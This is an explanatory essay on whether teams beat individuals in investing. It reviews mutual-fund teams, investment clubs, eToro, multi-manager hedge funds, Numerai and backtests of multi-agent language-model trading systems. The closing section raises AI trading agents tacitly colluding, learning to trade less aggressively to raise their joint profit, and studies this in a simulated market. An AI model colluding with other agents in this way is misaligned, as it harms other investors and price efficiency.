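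The whole improvement from combining strategies comes from lower volatility. Ten strategies that each earn 5% above cash still earn 5% above cash when combined, so a fund that wants a higher return has to borrow to hold more of the mix. A group can earn more than its average member without borrowing only if it gives more money to its better members or improves its members' decisions.

### How working together changes decisions

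A group can improve its decisions by dividing the work. Five managers who each follow 40 companies can cover 200 in the same depth, which gives the fund more independent bets. Members can also check one another's ideas. Suppose half of all investment ideas are good, and a manager approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Working alone, the manager approves 50 ideas out of 100, and 70% of those are good. If two such managers judge independently and both must agree, 84% of the approved ideas are good, but the pair approves only 29 out of 100 and rejects just over half of the good ones.

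That calculation fails if the second manager defers to the first. Members of a group often imitate whoever speaks first or sounds most certain. Some also leave the research to colleagues because everyone shares the credit. Meetings take time as well, and a price can move before a committee agrees.

Psychologists and economists have made opposite predictions about how groups combine their members' opinions. Under the "diversification of opinions" theory, a team settles close to its members' average view, so extreme opinions cancel out. Members may instead move toward the view of a dominant colleague, who tends to hold strong opinions, so the team becomes more extreme than its typical member. This is the "group shift" theory, and most laboratory experiments have found this effect.

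### Team-managed mutual funds

Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi tested the two theories on professional fund managers in *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?* They used 12,339 yearly records of US stock funds from 1994 to 2003, 39% of them from team-run funds. For each fund, they estimated exposure to the market, company size, cheapness and momentum, then measured how far each exposure was from the average for similar funds.

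Teams were 9% to 15% less extreme than solo managers, depending on the factor, and spread their money more evenly across industries. Solo managers were overrepresented among both the best and the worst funds, running 75% of the top 1% and 74% of the bottom 1% by returns, compared with 66% of the funds in the middle. The differences grew with team size and remained after Bär and colleagues adjusted for the funds' age, size, turnover and fees. This is evidence for averaging rather than group shift, at least in mutual funds.

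Solo managers earned slightly higher average returns than teams, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of two measures. *Risk management and team-managed mutual funds* (Bär, Ciccotello and Ruenzi, 2010) also found that teams earned slightly lower risk-adjusted returns after fees, but attracted significantly more new money. A fund company could therefore profit from appointing teams even if they invested no better.

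Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, argue that bad data had hidden the benefit of teams. Of the five earlier studies they list, two found that teams did worse than single managers and three found no difference. They checked the databases behind such studies against the official filings of 100 randomly chosen funds. The database that Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi used correctly identified whether a fund had one manager or several in 77 cases, an older Morningstar database in 83, and a newer one in 96.

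Using the newer database, Patel and Sarkissian studied 3,935 US stock funds from 1992 to 2010. The share run by teams rose from about 30% to 70% over that period. After adjusting for fund and manager characteristics, they found that teams outperformed individuals by 30 to 40 basis points a year before fees. The table's advantage column includes those adjustments, while the other columns are simple averages. The yearly alphas are the study's monthly figures multiplied by twelve.

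| Managers | Advantage over solo managers | Alpha before fees | Yearly expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.66% | 1.32% |
| 2 | 0.32% | 0.78% | 1.29% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 1.01% | 1.27% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.73% | 1.24% |
| 5 or more | 0.57% | 0.99% | 1.18% |

Patel and Sarkissian see the drop after three managers as broadly consistent with free-riding and coordination problems in larger teams. The rebound at five or more does not fit that explanation well, although the estimate for the largest teams is mostly not statistically significant. Teams of every size had negative alpha after expenses, though less negative than solo managers did.

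The data errors probably do not explain the whole disagreement. Patel and Sarkissian estimate that the older databases understate the benefit of teams by 40 to 50 basis points a year. But if the 23 errors in 100 were random, they would only cut the measured benefit roughly in half, say from 35 basis points to 18, and could not make it negative. So either the mislabeled funds also performed unusually, or the studies differ in some other way. Random errors would also have made teams and solo managers look more alike, so the finding that teams are less extreme is probably sound. Patel and Sarkissian also found that teams took less of the risk specific to individual holdings.

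Neither study randomly assigned managers to funds, so companies might have given teams to funds that were already doing well. Patel and Sarkissian found no sign of this. If anything, funds with poor past results were slightly more likely to switch to a team. At best, this evidence suggests that teams add a few tenths of a percentage point to returns before fees, which is much smaller than the gap between a typical good year and a typical bad one.

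### Investment clubs

In investment clubs, amateurs pool their money and choose stocks together. The most famous club, the Beardstown Ladies of Illinois, advertised a return of 23.4% a year in its best-selling book. A 1998 audit put the figure at 9.1%. A survey by the clubs' national association had reported that 60% of clubs beat the market.

*Too Many Cooks Spoil the Profits* (Barber and Odean, 2000) used brokerage records to track 166 investment clubs among 78,000 customers of a large discount broker from February 1991 to January 1997. After trading costs, 60% of the clubs trailed the market.

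| Return per year | Before trading costs | After trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and an index fund | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| Individual investors | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| Investment clubs | 17.0% | 14.1% |

Clubs trailed individuals by 1.7 percentage points before costs and 2.3 points after. Trading was expensive because the typical club purchase was only about $2,200, and commissions on buying and later selling a stock averaged 7%. Clubs also chose their trades badly, as the average club would have earned about 1.3 points a year more before costs, and 3.5 points more after, if it had kept the portfolio it held each January for the rest of the year. After costs, the clubs' alpha was −4.4% a year, adjusted for the market, company size and how cheap the stocks were.

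Pooling did give the clubs one benefit, diversification. They held 7.5 stocks on average, compared with 4.3 for individuals, and their monthly volatility was 6.0% instead of 8.7%. If cash paid about 4.5% a year, the average club had a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.46 and the average individual one of 0.40. The comparison is rough because many of the individuals also owned mutual funds and bonds, which made their total savings less volatile. An index fund would have provided far more diversification than a club did.

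Clubs may choose stocks poorly because members have to justify each purchase to one another. In *Reason based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, Barber, Heath and Odean found that both clubs and individuals favored stocks that were easy to defend, such as those of widely admired companies, and that clubs favored them more. Choosing stocks this way did not improve risk-adjusted returns, because other investors can see the same attractions and have already bid up the price. Discussion may therefore lead clubs to act on well-known arguments instead of a member's private insight that could have made money.

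### Copying other traders on eToro

Social trading sites let people pool their judgement without meeting. eToro, an online broker, shows customers one another's trades and past results. A customer can copy a single trade by hand or "mirror" another person, which makes eToro automatically copy all of that person's trades. In *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd in Financial Trading*, Pan, Altshuler and Pentland analyzed 5.8 million eToro trades from August 2010 to January 2012, most of them bets on the euro against the dollar.

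Only 16% of customers made a profit. The average trade lost 2.8% of the amount put into it, which is less surprising given that eToro allowed leverage of up to 400 times. But mirrored trades made a small profit on average, while trades people placed on their own lost money. The statistical test probably overstates the evidence for that profit, because one popular trader's decision can produce thousands of identical mirrored trades.

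The crowd was good at finding a few skilled traders but did poorly when it had to find many. Pan and colleagues simulated one portfolio that copied the most-followed traders each day and another that copied those with the highest past returns. With ten traders in each, the portfolios earned about the same, and the one based on followers had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio. With 50, only the portfolio based on past returns made a statistically significant profit, and with 100, neither did. Below the very top, a trader's rank by followers had little relation to performance.

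Pan and colleagues think customers chose traders partly because others had already chosen them. Customers could see follower counts, which were far more unequal than returns. If a thousand people follow a trader because a hundred did earlier, the later choices add almost no new information about the trader's skill. This is the high-ρ case in the averaging formula, despite the crowd's size.

Copying also made positions more extreme. Pan and colleagues compared the daily share of hand-copied trades that bet on a rise with the same share among independent trades. The copied share had about five times the variance and rose, on average, 1.37 points for each one-point rise in the independent share. Prices tended to move the other way after days when copiers strongly favored one direction, though the evidence for this was weak.

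This looks more like group shift than the behavior of mutual fund teams does. A likely reason is that a fund's managers must agree on one portfolio, while eToro users don't have to reconcile opposing views. In a laboratory market, *Copy Trading* found that showing people how well others had done increased their risk-taking, and letting them copy others increased it further.

More recent evidence from four Nordic countries also suggests that people consider more than skill when choosing whom to follow. *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* (Hull and Qi) found that investors preferred to follow people with high Sharpe ratios, but also those who traded often, were male, or shared their country or language. These influencers significantly changed their followers' portfolios, especially when they already had a large following.

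### Multi-manager hedge funds

Multi-manager hedge funds such as Citadel and Millennium divide their capital among many small teams, each with its own portfolio, and try to keep the teams' bets separate. One team might trade drug companies while another trades government bonds, and each team's pay depends mainly on its own profits. A central office decides how much capital each team receives, how much it may lose and which risks it must avoid.

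Loss limits are strict. Millennium reportedly halves the capital of a team that loses 5% and dismisses one that loses 7.5%. If a team's returns above cash fluctuate randomly around a steady average, the chance that it ever loses a fraction L of its starting capital is

e^(−2SL/σ)

where S is its true Sharpe ratio and σ its yearly volatility. For a team with a volatility of 5%, the chance of ever reaching a 5% loss is 100% without skill, 37% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 14% with a ratio of 1.0. Half of the unskilled teams would reach it in a little over two years. The firm can therefore act much sooner than if it waited for statistically significant evidence, at the cost of cutting the capital of some good teams.

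The central office can also lower the correlation between teams, which may be its most valuable job. Stock pickers in different industries can all be betting on a rising market without intending to. If the office measures that shared exposure and offsets it, for example by selling index futures, the remaining risk comes mostly from each team's own choices. For ten teams that each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise the combined Sharpe ratio from 0.67 to 1.31, assuming that hedging is cheap and doesn't change the teams' own ratios.

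Multi-manager funds borrow to turn this steadiness into higher returns, which makes them vulnerable when correlations rise. Suppose ten teams each have a volatility of 5% and the fund holds four times its capital in their combined portfolio. If ρ is 0.05, the fund's volatility is 7.6%. If ρ rises to 0.5 because the teams turn out to own similar stocks, volatility rises to 14.8% without anyone making a new trade. The fund may then have to sell, which pushes prices further against it and other funds with the same positions.

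Something like this may have happened in October 2026, when crowded technology positions fell in value. The table shows six multistrategy funds, which spread capital across several kinds of trading.

| Fund | 2025 | October 2026 | 2026 to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citadel Wellington | 10.2% | +1.7% | 15.3% |
| Millennium | 10.5% | −2.3% | 6.6% |
| Balyasny | 16.7% | −3.4% | −1.2% |
| ExodusPoint | 18.0% | −2.4% | 1.6% (to October) |
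| D.E. Shaw Composite | 18.5% | +0.7% | 16% (to October) |
| Schonfeld Strategic Partners | 12.5% | – | 5.2% |
| *Average hedge fund* | 11.8% | −1.2% | – |

The funds' 2025 returns come from Kumar (2026), *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, and the average for that year comes from Goldman Sachs' *2026 Hedge Fund Industry Outlook* (2026). The funds' 2026 returns come from two Hedgeweek articles based on Bloomberg's reporting, *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* and *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*. The October average comes from the fund administrator Citco, in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*.

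Four of the six funds beat the hedge-fund average in 2025, but only two beat the S&P 500's 17.9%. The index is a harsh benchmark for funds that try to avoid market exposure. Alpha would be a fairer measure, but outsiders cannot calculate it because the firms do not publish their monthly returns and factor exposures.

Returns varied widely in 2026 even among funds with a similar structure. Citadel and Balyasny both divide money among many teams under central control, yet one was up 15.3% at the end of November and the other was down 1.2%. In October, Balyasny, ExodusPoint and Millennium all lost more than the average hedge fund, so having many teams did not protect them. The quality of the teams, the overlap between their positions and how much the funds borrow must matter a great deal.

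In one example of central allocation, Millennium began withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside firms, Troluce and Axebrook, after both lost money. This protects Millennium's clients if the firms lacked skill, but one month of losses can't rule out bad luck, in which case Millennium gave up good managers at a low point.

Running such a fund is expensive. Many firms pass costs such as salaries and data on to clients, and also take a share of profits. Paying each team for its own results adds a further cost. If one team makes $50 million and another loses $50 million, the fund has earned nothing before costs but still owes the successful team a bonus. Combining teams is worthwhile only if the improvement in the Sharpe ratio outweighs these expenses.

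Size is another limit. *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026) reports that Citadel managed about $78 billion in early November and had returned roughly $33 billion of profits to clients between 2017 and 2025. Citadel probably returned the money because it could not invest unlimited amounts equally well.

These records don't cleanly test groups against individuals, because multi-manager firms hire people who have already done well, and the best-known firms are those that survived and grew. Nobody has published what the same teams would have earned on their own with the same capital. The case for central control therefore rests more on the arithmetic of correlated bets than on these firms' returns.

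### Numerai's pool of outside models

Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, gets its forecasts from outsiders. It gives them free, disguised data on stocks, and they use the data to train machine-learning models and submit predictions. Contributors can also stake a cryptocurrency called NMR on their models. Numerai pays those whose predictions do well and destroys some of the stake of those whose predictions do badly. It combines the predictions into a weighted average:

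combined forecast = Σsp / Σs

Here p is one model's prediction for a stock and s is the amount staked on that model. The weighting gives more influence to people who are confident enough to risk money and who have kept it through earlier rounds. It also favors rich people, so stake size is an imperfect guide to skill.

Numerai discourages imitation by scoring each model on how much it improves the combined forecast, a measure called Meta Model Contribution. A stake alone would not discourage imitation, because a thousand people could all submit the same good model. In *Numerai* (2025), a leading participant explains that rewards depend mainly on this score and warns that many people already use the easy, ready-made solutions.

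The mathematics supports this approach. If two strategies have Sharpe ratios of S₁ and S₂ and a correlation of ρ, the best mix of them has a ratio of

√((S₁² + S₂² − 2ρS₁S₂)/(1 − ρ²))

Suppose the existing pool has a ratio of 1.0. Adding a model with a ratio of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 with the pool leaves that ratio unchanged. Adding a model with a ratio of only 0.4 but no correlation with the pool raises it to 1.08. A fund that paid for individual performance would choose the first model, even though only the second improves the pool.

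Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* reports that the stake-weighted combination outperforms any single internal model. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because an average of many forecasts usually beats a typical member. A harder test would compare it with a combination of models built by Numerai's staff, to show whether the outsiders contribute anything that employees could not. Many of the outsiders add little. For example, Numerai's *2025V52*, the public page for one model, shows a contribution score of zero and a rank of 6,434.

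At Numerai, as in a multi-manager firm, the people who supply the ideas do not control the final portfolio. Numerai's main fund is market-neutral, meaning it balances purchases with short sales to cancel out general market movements. The company has also announced a contest for contributors to forecast how volatile each stock will be after common factors are removed. Better estimates of this volatility would help the fund decide how large each position should be, even if the return forecasts did not improve.

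The fund reportedly lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024, for a total gain of 4% over two years in which cash returned around 10%. Investors have still been enthusiastic. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in the year to December 2026, and that the main fund will close to new investors at $1 billion. Growth in assets includes new deposits as well as returns, so it is weak evidence of skill.

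Numerai now also accepts predictions from AI agents, and publishes files that show them how experienced contributors work. The files could bring in many more models, but if most agents follow the same instructions, their errors may be so similar that the combined forecast hardly improves.

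## Do teams of AI agents invest better than one agent?

Numerai combines forecasts from people and programs that work separately. Most developers of AI trading teams have instead copied the structure of an investment firm. In these multi-agent systems, several language-model agents divide the work and exchange messages before the system trades. The agents are often copies of one model with different instructions, so they may well make the same mistakes.

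### How a team makes one decision

TradingAgents, a 2024 design that later studies often use for comparison, follows the usual steps. Four analyst agents each write a report on a different topic: the company's accounts, the news, the mood on social media and recent prices. Two researcher agents read the reports and debate whether to buy the shares, one instructed to argue for buying and the other against. After a few rounds, another agent picks the stronger side, and a trader agent turns the verdict into a proposed order. Three risk agents, instructed to be bold, neutral and cautious, debate the proposal, and a manager agent makes the final decision.

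In FinCon, also from 2024, analyst agents report to a manager agent, which alone decides what to trade. The agents do not debate. A risk-control component tracks the average loss on the worst days and warns the manager when that loss grows. After each pass through the training period, it also compares the results with those of the previous pass and revises the advice that the manager and analysts receive.

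Dividing the work could help because analysts that read different documents may find more information than one agent would. Each agent also works from a short set of notes, while a single agent has to keep everything in one long conversation and may lose track of it. The debate is harder to justify because the two researchers read the same reports and argue assigned sides, so they add no new facts about the company. A team also uses far more computing power, and a single agent might do just as well if it used the same amount for extra research or repeated attempts.

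### Two backtests that favor teams

*QuantAgents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for a team. The system has four agents: one tests strategies in simulated trading, one measures risk, one follows the news and one manages the fund. The first three meet every week to write a market report and choose a strategy. They hold an extra meeting when a risk score passes 0.75. The score combines the portfolio's market exposure, its volatility, its largest sector holding and how hard its shares would be to sell.

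The table shows the results of a backtest on Nasdaq-100 stocks from 2021 through 2023.

| System | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantAgents (team) | 299.6% | 3.11 | 16.9% |
| HedgeAgents (team) | 230.4% | 2.41 | 23.7% |
| FinAgent (single agent) | 206.8% | 2.25 | 38.5% |
| FinMem (single agent) | 161.3% | 1.89 | 40.2% |
| *Nasdaq-100 index* | 32.5% | 0.64 | 35.6% |

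QuantAgents returned 58.7% a year, not far below the 66% that Medallion earned before fees, and cost $180 to run for the whole three years. That return is more likely to come from the model's memory of the period than from investing skill, because the language-model systems used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o whose training data covered almost the entire test period. Li and colleagues acknowledge that leaked information may have affected the backtest. The single agents' results are just as suspicious, since FinMem and FinAgent both earned less than a buy-and-hold investor on randomly chosen stocks in FINSABER's 20-year test.

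The comparison is also weak evidence about teamwork, because the systems differ in tools, memory and instructions as well as in the number of agents. When Li and colleagues removed one kind of meeting at a time, the total return fell to between 214% and 256%, but they kept all four agents in each test. They don't state the trading costs or the number of runs behind these figures.

They also report live gains of 112% on mainland Chinese shares and 98% on Hong Kong shares over the nine months to March 2025. No single agent traded alongside the team, and they don't compare the gains with an index, although Chinese share prices jumped in September 2024. The mainland portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 2.02 corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.7 over that period.

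*AlphaCrafter* (Yuan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a team with a single agent more directly. In the team, a group of agents invented formulas that might predict returns and tested them on past data. One further agent selected the formulas that suited current market conditions, and another built the portfolio. Ordinary code fixed the order of the steps and checked the results. In the single-agent version, one agent carried out the same programmed steps in one conversation. A third version kept the team but replaced the code with instructions in plain language.

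All three versions used Claude Opus 4.6 and traded from January 2024 to February 2026. Each trade cost 2 basis points in the Chinese market and 1 in the American market. The figures are averages over ten trials, leaving out the most extreme.

| Stocks | Version | Return per year | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | Team with code | 18.9% | 1.67 | 8.5% |
| CSI 300 | Team without code | 15.3% | 1.36 | 10.9% |
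| CSI 300 | Single agent | 14.8% | 1.15 | 12.2% |
| S&P 500 | Team with code | 15.7% | 1.34 | 8.0% |
| S&P 500 | Team without code | 14.5% | 1.28 | 8.6% |
| S&P 500 | Single agent | 10.0% | 0.86 | 11.4% |

The full team did better than the single agent in both markets, by more than the variation between trials would easily explain. But every trial covered the same 26 months. If the annual difference between the two portfolios' returns has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, its average over 26 months has a standard error of 5.4 points. The gaps in the table are 4.1 and 5.7 points, so they could be due to chance.

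In China, neither the code nor the division of labor seems to have raised returns much without the other. In the United States, most of the gain came from dividing the work. Yuan and colleagues think the single agent lost important steps in its long conversation. A developer could also fix that by having one agent save its results and start a new conversation for each step, but it would then be hard to say whether the system was one agent or several.

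Yuan and colleagues don't include a market index in their results. The CSI 300 rose by about 15% a year over nearly the same period, so the single agent roughly matched it and the team beat it by about 4 percentage points a year. The S&P 500 returned about 21% a year over 2024 and 2025, more than any version did, but the American portfolios were designed to have net market exposure of only about 40%. Alpha would be a fairer measure, but the researchers don't report it. They also don't say how much computing power each version used.

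The researchers hid the stocks' tickers to limit look-ahead bias, but the data included news and company announcements, which can identify a company. They also acknowledge that the models' training data may overlap with the backtest. They then ran the team in a simulated account from March to June 2026, after the training data ended, but did not run the single-agent version. On American stocks in that test, a simple trend-following rule earned an annualized 18.8%, while the team earned 14.0% to 16.3%, depending on which of three models it used. The team's Sharpe ratios were higher, however.

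### Single agents against a debating team

*AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that single agents usually did better than teams. The researchers ran TradingAgents, a team of agents, and a single agent on the same seven language models, and gave both access to the same prices, company accounts, news, Reddit posts and economic data. The single agent could make up to eight requests for data before deciding to buy, sell or hold. The backtest covered Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla from January to June 2025, with a fee of 0.1% per trade. The table gives annualized returns, averaged over the five stocks and three runs.

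| Model | Team's return | Single agent's return | Team's Sharpe ratio | Single agent's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.3% | −1.7% | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 4.5% | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B | −2.6% | 5.4% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −6.4% | 8.4% | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2 | −4.0% | −1.7% | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.3% | 6.7% | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 9.4% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
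| *Buy and hold* | 12.9% | 12.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Deng and colleagues write that the single agent beat the team with every model except GPT-4o. That is true of the Sharpe ratios, but the team also had a slightly higher return with Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model. The researchers suggest that debate between weaker models adds noise or amplifies false claims.

With GPT-4o, the team beat the single agent because of one stock, so the result doesn't show that teams work once the model is good enough. On Tesla, the team gained 37% and the single agent lost 38%. On the other four stocks, the team's average return was 11%, compared with 21% for the single agent.

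The single agents' wins are not strong evidence of skill either, since none of them beat buying and holding the five stocks. With six of the seven models, the single agent had a larger drawdown than the team, which suggests that it kept more of its money in shares. Because the five stocks rose on average, an agent that was more willing to buy would have earned more than the team even without skill. A test of alpha could help show whether the wins came from skill or from holding more shares, but half a year of trading in five stocks would probably be too short for a clear answer.

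Look-ahead bias is a smaller problem here than in the QuantAgents backtest. Four of the models date from 2024, before the test began. The other three came out in 2025 and may have seen some of the period in training, but each model was used for both the team and the single agent, so both had the same knowledge. A more serious problem is that Deng and colleagues kept TradingAgents' original instructions for the team but wrote their own for the single agent, which was the basis for the system they were developing.

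The team lost to the single agent despite using more computing power. With Qwen2.5-7B, the team generated about 27,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per decision, compared with 3,100 for the single agent. Deng and colleagues did not try using the same number of tokens to run the single agent almost nine times and combine its answers.

Training had a much larger effect than the number of agents. Training the Qwen2.5-7B single agent with rewards for decisions that matched later price movements raised its return from 4.5% to 34.9%. However, this result was sensitive to how the training defined a strong rise. The definition was a weighted average of future returns above 1.5%, and moving that threshold by half a percentage point in either direction cut the return to about 20% or 21%.

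### Which agents help a team

A team can also do badly because it has the wrong members. Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, tested this by comparing different team designs on the 100 largest Japanese stocks. They did not test an agent working alone, so their results do not show whether a team beats an individual.

The full team has seven agents. Four analysts assess each stock's price trends, financial figures, business reports and news. A sector agent compares the stock with others in its industry, another agent assesses the economy, and a manager gives each stock a final score from 0 to 100. Once a month, the program buys the stocks with the highest scores and sells short an equal number with the lowest.

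Miyazaki and colleagues ran the backtest with GPT-4o on the period from September 2023 to November 2025, and repeated each main test 50 times. They say the model's training data ended in August 2023. DeepFund's developers say it ended in October, which would make it overlap with at most two of the 27 months tested. Miyazaki and colleagues mention trading costs only for a separate test that mixed the strategy with a stock index.

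They first compared detailed tasks with vague ones. In the detailed version, the price and financial analysts received standard calculations, such as momentum over several periods and return on equity. In the vague version, they received the raw prices and accounts. The detailed version had a higher Sharpe ratio at four of the five portfolio sizes, for example 0.90 instead of 0.63 with 50 stocks. With ten stocks it did slightly worse, but not statistically significantly so. The detailed version probably did better because ordinary software calculates these figures more reliably than a language model does. If so, a single agent would benefit too.

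Miyazaki and colleagues then removed one agent at a time. The table shows how the Sharpe ratio changed for portfolios of 50 stocks.

| Agent removed | Detailed tasks (0.90 with all agents) | Vague tasks (0.63 with all agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Price trends | −0.66 | +0.40 |
| Financial figures | +0.20 | +0.34 |
| Business reports | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| News | +0.25 | −0.57 |
| Economy | +0.16 | +0.41 |

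Most of the agents made the team worse. When the tasks were detailed, only the price analyst helped, and removing any other agent raised the Sharpe ratio at every portfolio size. The news analyst was the valuable agent when the tasks were vague, so an agent's usefulness depends heavily on what the rest of the team is doing.

The team also seems to have given too much weight to the less useful reports. Miyazaki and colleagues measured how closely the sector agent's text resembled each analyst's, on a scale where 1 means the same content. The similarity was 0.51 for the analyst of business reports and 0.48 for the analyst of financial figures, but only 0.42 for the price analyst, which contributed most to the returns. The price analyst's score was slightly lower, at 0.40, when the tasks were less detailed.

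Many of these differences are highly statistically significant across the 50 runs, but all the runs traded the same 27 months. If Japanese stocks followed trends in that period, an agent that reads price trends would look essential.

### How teams do on other kinds of work

The largest controlled comparison of teams with single agents involves no trading at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, design and task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

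- Independent agents work alone, and the program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A centralized team has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results.
- A decentralized team debates until it reaches a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets its members talk to one another.

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, instructions and limit on computing. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise of 81% from 34.9% means a score of 63.1%.

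| Tasks | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a game (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. The best and worst results depended on how easily the work could be divided. In PlanCraft, agents make objects in the game Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team split these steps among three agents, two of which had nothing useful to do, and used much of its budget on messages.

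The best evidence that teams of agents are useful in finance comes from Finance-Agent, a set of 50 questions of the kind a junior analyst might answer from company filings and news. In a team, one agent can read the filings while another follows regulators and a third studies the company's operations. But Finance-Agent measures whether answers are correct, not whether an investor could profit from them. An agent may describe a company's debts perfectly and still not beat the market, because the share price already reflects them.

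On these questions, even agents that never communicated scored 57% higher than a single agent, so discussion may not account for most of the gain. They may have scored higher because they did more research. Across the study, teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than single agents, although their budgets had the same upper limit. Teams also solved far fewer tasks per token.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of a task set right, because there are fewer mistakes left to fix and coordination costs just as much. In their regression, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

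0.040 − 0.236p

where p is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at p = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

This threshold is rough, because the 0.040 estimate is not statistically different from zero and two of the task sets don't fit the rule well. The best team improved on a single agent's 62.9% in office work, while a centralized team did much worse than a single agent's 34.4% on command-line tasks. The 0.236 estimate also lost its statistical significance once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks, although they call the falling returns their most robust finding. The direct effect of the single agent's score remained significant, but it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

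The paper reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, based on records of what the agents wrote, and don't measure how many more mistakes the agents make. On average, independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.2. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. Checking answers before combining them therefore helps, but by much less than readers might infer from the two factors.

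Agents on the same team should in theory make less similar mistakes if they run on different models. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research and found little benefit. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model, and decentralized mixed teams scored 2.0 points above.

An investment firm does both kinds of work. Research on 500 companies is easy to divide among agents, while managing a portfolio is more like PlanCraft, because each trade depends on the cash and positions left by earlier trades. The results therefore suggest using many agents for research and one for the final decision, as FinCon does. But they don't show that this would raise returns. The 45% threshold also probably doesn't apply to forecasting share prices, where even good forecasts are only slightly better than chance.

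### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the team and the single agent the same model, data, tools and amount of computing. It would also compare both with the average of several independent runs of the single agent, which by the averaging formula removes some of the random error without any discussion. If a debating team cannot beat that average, the debate is not worth running. None of the four trading studies included this comparison. The study by Kim and colleagues did use independent agents, but its program joined their answers together instead of averaging them.

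A fair test of teams against single agents would need data from after the model's training cutoff, or data with names and dates disguised. Researchers would need to run every version with several random seeds and measure alpha after costs, which none of the trading studies reported. They would also need to keep the surrounding program the same, since it probably determined one team's trades in Agent Market Arena.

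Comparing the portfolios' returns alone would take too long. Suppose the team earns 2 percentage points of alpha a year more than the averaged single agent, and the gap between them has a volatility of 5 points. It would take 25 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Comparing forecasts for individual stocks is much faster. If the team's forecasts and the averaged agent's have a correlation of ρ, the difference in their forecasting skill over N independent forecasts has a standard error of about

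√(2(1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ at 0.8, a team with a skill of 0.03 would need about 16,000 forecasts to show that it was better than a rival with a skill of 0.02. That is one forecast a month for each of 500 stocks over 32 months, provided the researchers first remove the effects of the market and other common factors from the returns. The team could make that many forecasts on disguised historical data without waiting 32 months.

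## What happens when many AI traders share a market?

Agents that run on the same model can repeat one another's mistakes, whether they work on the same team or at rival firms. When agents at rival firms make the same mistake, their trades move prices for everyone. Traders with similar systems may compete away an advantage they share, crowd into the same positions and lose money at the same time, or learn to raise their joint profit by trading less aggressively. These effects help and harm different people.

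Competition among traders helps other investors by bringing prices closer to what assets are worth. Suppose n traders know an asset's true value, and each order moves the price in proportion to the order's size. If every trader maximizes their own profit, together they move the price n/(n + 1) of the way to the true value. Two traders would close 67% of the gap, and nine would close 90%. The nine would earn about 60% less in total than the two, and each of the nine would earn 91% less than each of the two.

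Crowding can leave average returns unchanged, but it makes traders lose money at the same time. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of capital and borrows to hold $4 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $200 million and has to sell $600 million of shares to bring its holdings back to four times its capital. Ten such funds holding the same shares would have to sell $6 billion of them at once, which would push the price down further.

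Tacit collusion means that traders earn more than they would by competing, without agreeing to cooperate. If the n informed traders acted as a single firm, they would stop buying once the price had covered half the gap. Two traders would earn 12.5% more this way than by competing, and nine would earn 2.8 times as much. But each would profit from trading a little more than its share, so economists have usually assumed that people need to communicate to keep this up.

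### A market with two learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs can learn this restraint by themselves. In each period of their simulated market, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value, much as an option does on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders, two in the main experiments, know the true value and decide how much to buy or sell.
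- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Inattentive investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below the long-run average.
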